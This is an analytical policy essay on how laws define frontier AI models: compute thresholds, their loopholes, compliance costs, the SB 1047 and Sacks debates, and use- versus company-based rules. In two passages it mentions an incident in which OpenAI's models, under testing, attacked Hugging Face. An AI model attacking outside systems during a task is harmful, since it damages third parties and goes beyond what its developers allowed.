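Gradual efficiency gains are roughly predictable. A bigger problem for compute thresholds is that developers can sometimes get a very capable model while staying far below the threshold. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari summarises four ways of doing this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, and using more computation when the model is run.

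California's wording deals with some of this by counting the compute used in later modifications as well as in the original training run. But its definition of a frontier developer seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and another fine-tunes it with a further 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company did not itself use enough compute to count as a frontier developer. On this reading, neither company has any duties, even though the fine-tuned model is in the class.

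The clause is sensible because, without it, a student who slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. SB 1047 tried to avoid both problems by setting a separate threshold for modifications. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That rule would have exempted the student, but it would not have applied to the second company, because its starting model was below the threshold for covered models.

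Compute is harder to count for distilled models, because the smaller model benefits from compute that somebody else spent on the larger one. California's definition lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher or to write its answers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that distillation and large amounts of AI-generated training data complicate the accounting. New York's original clause was meant to solve this, and its $5 million threshold was low enough to cover many serious projects. But regulators would have had to prove where a developer's training data came from, which is often difficult. Now that the clause is gone, New York counts a distilled model only if it passes the same 10^26 threshold as any other model.

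Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between compute and capability. Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute, which excludes reinforcement learning, as their example of a proxy that went wrong. Both states count reinforcement learning, so their totals are better measures than pre-training compute alone. But even a complete total can mislead if one kind of training improves a model more per operation than another.

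GPT-5 is the clearest example. OpenAI has not published the totals, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still the better model and took the top score on Epoch AI's index. If the law had defined a frontier model as one trained with more compute than any system already in use, as one 2023 proposal might have done, GPT-5 would probably have been outside the class. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to return to larger training runs, so the example shows only that the link between compute and capability can break temporarily.

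None of the current lines takes account of the computation a model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The figures are illustrative, but the effect is real. The danger also depends on the user's budget, since a model that is harmless when a user spends a dollar running it may be dangerous when a user spends $10,000. Developers cannot add this computation to the training total in advance because they do not know how much their users will spend.

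A class defined by general capability can leave out dangerous specialized models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field even if it scores poorly on general tests. A model trained only on biological data could also fail to meet California's requirement of a "broad data set", however much compute was used to train it.

### Compute as a first filter

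According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute need not mean more risk. If so, any compute threshold would soon be out of date. Other researchers accept much of this evidence and still defend thresholds. Belfield argues that regulating by capabilities would be more direct, but that governments often learn about those only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. A compute threshold can therefore be more useful than a more accurate test applied later, because it gives governments a warning before training, even if an imperfect one.

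Belfield's case relies on compute continuing to drive progress. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could easily spread training across many sites. Two years later, algorithmic improvement looks like a more serious problem for his case.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to a draft of their report. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them agreed that they have significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter. Heim and Koessler hold the same view.

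How low the line should be depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP and ten of them exceed 10^26. Four of those ten are dangerous, and so is one of the other 40. The lower line catches one more dangerous model but also brings in 39 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the developer only has to run some tests and report the results, but probably not if the developer has to wait for a licence. Compute is more useful as a low threshold for light duties, with heavier duties for models that do badly in the tests, than as a single threshold that determines every duty.

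This arrangement still misses dangerous models below the filter, so regulators also need a way to add individual models to the class. In the EU, the Commission can designate them. A scientific panel can alert it to models below the threshold, and the criteria it can consider include test results, dataset size and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The drawback is that a developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP cannot be sure it will stay outside the class. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by designating models only on evidence of a specific dangerous capability.

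Regulators also need a way to exempt harmless models from the class. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could do this quickly. They expect some errors to remain, and an exemption is only as reliable as the tests it is based on.

### Joining criteria with "and" or "or"

Combining several criteria makes the class smaller if a law requires a model to meet all of them, and larger if meeting any one is enough.

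For a model to be covered, SB 1047 required both a large amount of training compute and a training cost above $100 million. The cost test would have protected small developers, but it would also have removed models from the class as prices fell. If a run of 10^26 FLOP cost just over $100 million and the price of computation then halved, the same run would fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable. The bill allowed a state body to set a new compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million condition would still have applied.

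California's current law combines compute and revenue tests only for its heavier tier, which requires both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few sales would be a frontier developer but not a large one, however dangerous its model. Bommasani and colleagues found this weakness in tests of company size, although the law limits its effect by imposing some duties on every frontier developer.

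For public safety, it is usually better to let a model enter the class by meeting any one criterion than to require it to meet them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a model could qualify through its general capability or through a high score in one field of risk, so a biology model could enter because of what it can do in biology. Legislators can better protect small developers by reducing the paperwork that the duties require than by leaving their dangerous models out of the class.

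### Changing the number in time

Defences of compute thresholds assume somebody will update them. California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit and send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These are essentially the three criteria that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The department must also consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards.

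The department can only recommend changes to the threshold, which the legislature must then enact. If that took two years and the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold each year, the threshold would be nine times too high by the time it changed, or 36 times too high if the compute fell sixfold each year. New York's office starts later still, with its first annual report due in 2028. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, but its review has been under discussion since at least the summer of 2025.

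An automatic formula would be faster, but if its efficiency estimate were wrong, the line could stay in the wrong place for a long time. A formula also could not replace compute with a better measure, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators need the power to change the measure as well as the number. A regulator with that power could still give developers reasonable certainty by applying the line in force on the day a training run began.

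## Who falls inside the line and what it costs them

Anderljung and colleagues warned against overregulation and expected that regulating only a narrow class of models would spare small developers. They suggested exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which in mid-2023 would have exempted anyone who could not spend around $100 million on computation for a single model. The exemption protects small developers only if they stay below the line and the companies above it bear the costs of regulation themselves.

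### Models and developers above the lines

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. It could not rule out another 22. Many developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred their models' compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

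Only 12 developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. Most of the other nine developers were large companies such as Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, but Inflection and Mistral were young start-ups. A line at 10^26 FLOP would have left both out. On Epoch AI's estimates, at most four of the 12 developers had a model above that line: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The exemption proposed in 2023 would therefore still have covered every small developer on the list two years later.

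The EU's lower line is much easier to reach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

No newer public tally of this kind seems to exist, so the numbers for later years are forecasts. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and would divide that share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead based its forecast on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released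 each year.

| Forecast | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they may miss obscure ones.

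The number of models a law covers will differ from these totals. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and that it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. But the EU's rules could apply to companies that modify somebody else's model, which would add to the total.

For small developers, the number of companies matters more than the number of models. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list had made almost three models each on average. At that rate, the 81 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 30 developers. The number is probably lower, because the leaders keep releasing new models, but it would still be several times the four developers in 2025. Some of the new developers could be fairly small, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve.

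A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the class small. Kumar and Manning forecast that only 14 to 16 new models a year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. But as the threshold rose, older models would drop out of the class even if they were still dangerous.

### What four developers would owe

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 1/240 of the EU's threshold and 1/2,400 of California's and New York's, so the laboratory has no duties under the state laws. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and if the laboratory released this one for general use, it would still be far below the threshold for the heavier duties. New York's law might not cover a state university regardless of what it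 trains, because the definition of a "person" quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists companies and individuals and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

**A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model** might adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with another 10^23 FLOP, about 0.3% of what Meta used. The total would still be below 10^26, so the state laws would not apply. Even if the original model were above that line, New York's law would not bind the start-up, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

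The EU case is less simple because Meta's model is above the EU's threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the change is large, and it suggested a third of the original training compute as the dividing line. The start-up would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to cross that line, over 100 times as much as it did.

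**A company with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model and $300 million of revenue** has no obligations under the California and New York laws, because its model is below their thresholds. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, regardless of the company's revenue. The company therefore has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Of the four developers, this one would gain most if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

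All four laws apply to **a company above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million of revenue**. In California, it must publish a safety framework, update it every year, send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025). New York will require similar disclosures from January 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), the company must also file a disclosure statement with a state office, renew it at least every two years and pay a "required share". Illinois adds third-party audits of whether a company is following its own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

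| Developer | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Nothing for research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | Nothing unless the change is large | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $300 million | Systemic-risk duties | Nothing | Nothing | Apparently nothing |
| Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million | Systemic-risk duties | Framework, reports, risk assessments | Similar duties, plus a filed statement and a payment | Similar duties, plus audits |

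The Illinois column relies on Transformer's description of the bill as applying only to the very largest developers.

If a company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million, California and New York require it to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but not a full safety framework. A small company is most likely to come under the state laws this way. New York counts the revenue of affiliates, so a 50-person laboratory that belongs to a large corporation is not exempt from the framework requirement.

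Lawyers' summaries are not always exact enough to settle such cases. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the heavier tier at $500 million "or greater", but the statute's wording is "in excess of" $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, while other summaries give $3 million for a repeat violation. Even a summary by the California Legislature (2025) describes its law's duties as falling on large developers, although some apply to every frontier developer.

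### What compliance costs

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what a frontier developer spends, in money or staff, on complying with any of these laws, so the evidence is indirect. Transformer called the Illinois bill "not a particularly burdensome bill" and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Their support suggests that two of the richest developers can afford the duties, but it is weak evidence about a company that has only just reached $500 million in revenue.

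The *Advanced AI Framework*, a federal proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June, would require a developer to publish a safety framework, a system card for each substantially more capable model, and a risk report at least every six months. The developer would also certify each year that it had followed its safety framework, and regularly give an independent evaluator access to its best models and unredacted reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish system cards, so that duty would add little to their costs. A company that had never tested whether a model could help with biological weapons would have to hire people able to run such tests, which would probably cost more than the paperwork.

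If a hypothetical company needed 20 employees at $400,000 each and $2 million of outside evaluation to comply, it would spend $10 million a year. That would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 2% to the cost of a $500 million run. Most of the expense is fixed, so it would be a heavier burden for smaller companies.

| Annual revenue | Share taken by a fixed cost of $10 million |
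|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% |
| $300 million | 3.3% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |

The rules could ruin the company in the first row, so the exemption is worth a great deal to it. In California and New York's heavier tier, the company that has just crossed $500 million in revenue pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the one with $10 billion. On these numbers, a New York fine of $1 million would be only a tenth of the yearly cost of compliance, so the fine alone would be a poor deterrent.

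Serious safety work can cost much more than reporting. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to join them. If each cost $500,000 a year, 100 people would cost $50 million, a sixth of the revenue of a company with $300 million in revenue. No law requires Anthropic to do this, so the staffing reflects its own judgment of what the work is worth. A smaller company with fewer products might need fewer people.

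Delay may be the largest burden. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Open-weight models can be only four months behind on some tests, and a 90-day wait is three-quarters of that gap. But the developer could still sell the model while it waited, so it would not lose its whole lead.

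### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which on its face left out nearly every start-up. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that some venture capital firms nonetheless spread a rumour in 2024 that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation, called this a misrepresentation. The rumour probably grew out of an early draft under which a developer that lied in its safety certification could have been guilty of perjury. That provision applied only to developers of models the bill covered, and the legislature later removed it.

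Opponents had a better argument about start-ups that build on other companies' models. If the law made a developer responsible for every modified copy of its published weights, it might stop publishing them, and start-ups would lose a free model to build on. The bill's supporters responded with amendments. One required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of a model it controlled. Another set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for modifications, above which the company that modified the model would be responsible for the result. That much computation would have cost around $30 million at mid-2023 prices, far more than most start-ups spend on fine-tuning.

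The amendments addressed much of the objection, but a cautious publisher might still have worried about being sued over a copy that someone else had altered. Nobody knows how developers would have reacted, because the governor vetoed the bill.

California's next attempt, SB 53, mainly required disclosure and applied its heavier duties only to companies with high revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes the rules as an attempt to keep the burden off smaller providers, and reports that Anthropic backed them after reflecting on the failure of SB 1047.

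### David Sacks and the federal draft

The dispute returned in October 2026, when Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft federal bill. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

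The Anthropic framework's rules apply only to companies that meet a compute test and also either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few people would call such a company a start-up. The $300 million company in the third case would be exempt unless its research spending exceeded $1 billion. Sacks would have a strong case if compute were the only test, because 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million at mid-2023 prices and costs less now.

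Sacks's prediction about start-ups is right if the bill drops the framework's size test, and wrong for the foreseeable future if the bill keeps it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) likewise describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas into legal form.

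He is partly right to say "eventually", even with the size test. A software company could earn $500 million from AI features that run on its own modest model, and the rules would then cover it even though it was nowhere near the frontier. The framework would also have an agency review the criteria every year, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense once dangerous models need less compute. That could bring in smaller developers, but it would do so because their models had become dangerous, which is a much better reason than the price of chips.

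Anthropic's preferred size threshold has risen. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, mentioned a revenue cutoff of around $100 million and asked start-ups for their views. That cutoff would have included the $300 million company.

The draft would also make it hard for the government to halt a model. According to CNA, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Most later criticism was that this was too weak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino responds to four criticisms, about overriding state law, the power to block models, the thresholds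 of harm and the lessons of the summer's incidents. None concerns small developers, so he does not answer Sacks's objection there.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further than the framework. InfoCom reports that he wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. These duties would cost much more than publishing reports, so the size test would matter more to any company near the line.

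### Costs that reach firms outside the line

A law can affect companies it does not cover. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* says most New York businesses will not be regulated directly but may notice the effects when they assess suppliers. Baker Botts expects safety testing, incident reporting and security to shape future contracts between AI companies and their customers. For example, a developer that must report serious incidents within 15 days might require every customer to report problems within two days, and a five-person start-up would have to assign someone to do the reporting.

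The legal duty stays with the developer, and customers could benefit, since a start-up that now has to take a supplier's word about safety could read a published risk report instead. But the start-up may have little power to negotiate, and a developer's lawyers will usually ask for more than the law requires. Both law firms are making predictions, and they sell advice on the subject. Neither gives an example of a small company that has had to accept such terms.

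Losing open-weight models would hurt small firms much more than an extra clause in a contract would. Some open-weight models cost a small fraction of what the leading hosted ones do, so a start-up that had to switch could see its bills rise many times over. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a polemic for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argues that open-weight models let start-ups innovate without paying a few gatekeepers. It accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on these models because they threaten its business.

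Wilcox is right about the benefit and about Anthropic's commercial interest. But the state laws require disclosure and do not forbid publishing weights, and Wilcox gives no case of a developer that withheld a model because of them. The Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models kept releasing them in 2026. A power to block dangerous models would be a more serious threat to open-weight releases, because a regulator would have more reason to block a model that nobody can recall. Blocking a model that really was dangerous would be the purpose of the rule, but start-ups would still lose something valuable, and a legislature should take that loss into account.

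### Whether the rules protect incumbents

In October 2025, Sacks also accused Anthropic more broadly of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The exemptions answer the charge better than agreement with the administration does, because a law that covers Anthropic and leaves out a start-up raises Anthropic's costs and not the start-up's.

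Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slower pace. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the two companies they had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected they wanted a regulatory approval process to override product liability, and evaluators to police competitors that were not even at the frontier.

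The post identifies a real danger, because a licence that shielded its holder from lawsuits would be worth a lot to a company that could afford one. Under Amodei's November proposals, however, companies would remain liable even if they followed the new rules. He also argues that relying on companies to slow down voluntarily would put the public at risk if even one abandoned its commitments. Sacks's description of the market also weakens his argument. If two companies already had a duopoly in September 2026, when Congress had passed no law on frontier models, federal regulation cannot have created it.

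Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) repeats a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that San Francisco's sandwich shops face more rules than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Regulation probably limits the number of restaurants, but the city still has more than 3,000, so a regulated trade can stay competitive. The comparison is less helpful for frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. So few companies can afford to develop one that losing a single challenger would matter far more than losing a restaurant.

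The companies that support these rules also help to write them. Besides Anthropic's draft, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. Sacks thinks Anthropic's draft would burden its rivals, while Mowshowitz thinks it puts the company's business interests ahead of a strong power to stop dangerous models. Both could be right if the duties were light for Anthropic but heavy for a company a twentieth of its size.

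The charge is most plausible for such mid-sized challengers. There seems to be no documented case of a company closing, selling itself or staying below the line because of a frontier law, but a fixed cost favours the companies with the most revenue because it takes a smaller share of it. The delays that Sacks predicts, with models waiting in "long queues" for testing and approval, would also favour those companies, since a company with one model has nothing newer to sell while it waits. A legislature could reduce the advantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue, paying evaluators from a common fund and setting deadlines for the government's own tests.

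## Rules on models compared with rules on uses and on companies

Even if frontier models are dangerous, a legislature has alternatives to regulating them as a class. It could regulate what people do with AI, whichever model they use (use-based regulation). It could regulate the companies that do the most advanced work, whichever models they own (entity-based regulation). Or it could concentrate on protecting likely targets of attack. A country can do all of these at once, so the dispute is mainly about which approach to rely on most to prevent severe harm.

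### Rules on uses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, answered the 2023 paper within four days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He wanted governments to regulate the use of models and leave their development alone. He argued that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. In his view, a developer can make it safe only by keeping the full model to a few insiders and offering everyone else a restricted service. If AI becomes as powerful as the proposal's supporters fear, those insiders would have enormous power, and others would steal the weights or train their own models to catch up. Howard would instead make people liable for what they do with a model, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

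Howard's argument relies partly on the claim that developing a model cannot harm anyone, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face makes this hard to maintain, since OpenAI's models attacked the company while OpenAI was only testing them. Howard could fairly answer that a test is also a use, but a rule about how developers run their own tests is still a rule for developers, which he wanted to avoid. His worry about power is more persuasive, but it counts mainly against rules that decide who may hold the weights, since a duty to test and report doesn't change who has access.

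Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he complained that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have held even basic functions to strict standards if a large model performed them. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

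The warning about small models was reasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at programming, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. But this is an objection to compute thresholds, and rules on uses would not solve the problem, because a terrorist is no more likely to obey them with a small model than with a large one.

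In the same message, Newsom still supported some rules for developers, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of where a model is deployed. He may therefore have objected more to what SB 1047 required than to its targeting of models.

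The main reply to the case for regulating uses, which Anderljung and colleagues had already given, is that criminals, terrorists and hostile states do not comply. Rules on lending work because regulators can find a bank, revoke its licence and penalise it. Someone who makes a pathogen is already committing a grave crime, so also banning the use of AI to do it would add very little. Liability would also do little, because no attacker could pay for the damage of a pandemic. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if governments let developers build unsafe systems and then restrict how people use them, they cannot enforce the restrictions on the users, let alone on the systems.

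Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than they sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. A rule like this could bind almost every large employer in the state, rather than the few companies bound by a rule for developers.

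Rules on uses can still be worthwhile for harms such as unfair lending, because a bank knows what it is using a model for and the developer usually does not. The developer is better placed to prevent severe harm, because it can still add a safeguard or withhold the weights, while the person causing the harm is trying to avoid the law.

### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers. Their sample law covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. They leave open what these companies should have to do, and the options they give range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

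Some supporters of rules on companies compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted model is like the bank's products because the developer has to keep it safe every day, while an open-weight model is more like the drug because the developer gives up control of it at release.

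Regulating companies avoids several questions about compute. Under a compute threshold, officials have to decide whether to count the operations used to generate artificial training data, whether to count part of a run twice if it fails and restarts, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also have to decide when an altered model counts as new, since developers constantly fine-tune and combine old models. A company above a spending threshold could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models, and report especially risky decisions as it made them.

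The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival steal an important training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security, or run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only when combined. A rule about how OpenAI contained its tests would have applied directly to the July 2026 intrusion, while knowing how much compute went into each model would have helped very little.

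The sample law counts only spending on models trained on extensive, diverse data with the aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning, so officials would still have to decide what kind of model a company was developing. They would need less precision, though, because a company that spends $5 billion exceeds the threshold however they settle the doubtful cases. Officials would also still have to judge whether a capability was dangerous and whether the safeguards worked.

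A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They think such attempts would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A small firm with a dangerous model is a much harder problem. Suppose a company spends $200 million a year and uses slightly more than 10^26 operations to train a model that can attack well-defended networks. California's law would impose at least its lighter duties on the company, but a $1 billion spending test would not cover it. If better algorithms later let the company build the same model with 10^25 operations, neither rule would cover it.

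Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer. They suggest that a second set of company rules might work if only a few firms behind the frontier were building such models. If many were, governments might consider strict limits on who could possess or use powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

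The table compares the rules in five cases. "Rules on models" means a compute threshold that officials cannot waive, and "rules on companies" means a $1 billion spending test.

| Case | Rules on uses | Rules on models | Rules on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI system unfairly refuses loans | Apply directly | Help little | Help little |
| A criminal asks a leading hosted model for help with a pathogen | Punish the criminal, if caught | Can require safeguards | Can require safeguards |
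| A large developer lets a rival steal its training method | Do not apply | May not apply | Apply directly |
| A mid-sized firm trains a dangerous model above the threshold | Do not bind the firm | Apply directly | Do not apply |
| A small firm publishes a dangerous model trained with little compute | Do not bind the firm | Do not apply | Do not apply |

No rule in the table deals with the last case, and it is the one that better algorithms make more likely.

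In practice, legislatures have combined rules on models with rules on companies. California's heavier duties, for example, depend on both compute and revenue, and many concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a mix could be a sensible intermediate step. A law that covered any company that met either a spending test or a compute test would deal with the third and fourth cases together.

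### Whether better defences could replace the rules

A defence works even against people no regulator can reach. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer learned what to order from an American model, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook. Defences therefore have a clear advantage in the small-firm case.

Howard wanted governments to secure benchtop DNA printers and places such as chemical laboratories. He argued that AI could help to find the weak points, because an AI system cannot use a target that it cannot identify. He conceded that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but argued that it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

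This is a good reason to improve defences with or without rules on models, but a weaker reason to do without those rules. Defenders have to find the weakness before the attacker does, which may take an equally good model. Somebody then has to pay for the repair and carry it out everywhere, because an attacker needs only one laboratory or hospital where it hasn't been done.

Suppose that 100 people try to make a pathogen with the help of a hosted model, that the model's safeguards stop half of them, and that DNA screening stops half of the rest. Then 25 get through. Screening alone would have stopped 50 people, but with the safeguards in place it stops only 25 more, so each measure partly replaces the other. If all 100 people instead use an open-weight model without safeguards, screening provides all the protection and 50 get through. Screening could make the safeguards unnecessary only if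 it stopped nearly everyone.

Some defences, such as DNA screening and disconnecting old factory equipment from the internet, need no warning from developers because they are worthwhile whatever next year's models can do. Others depend on details that a developer usually learns first, such as which kinds of software flaw its new model can exploit. For these, defenders still need early warning, which a reporting duty can provide.

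Ball and Ramakrishnan would support massive spending on defence if dangerous capabilities became widespread. They expect defenders to need frontier models, so the question of how to regulate the companies that make them would remain. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether future models would help attackers or defenders more. If the models help attackers more, a country that relied on defence alone would be in serious danger.

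Rules for developers mainly burden a few rich companies, whereas hospitals, water suppliers and DNA manufacturers would have to pay for many of the defences. Public money could offset their costs.

### What disclosure laws have produced so far

Disclosure is the mildest duty a law could place on developers. They have to report what they know about a model's risks but can still decide whether to release it. California's SB 53 has required this since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Companies choose and describe their own safety practices, and government bodies are meant to check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence before deciding whether stricter rules are necessary.

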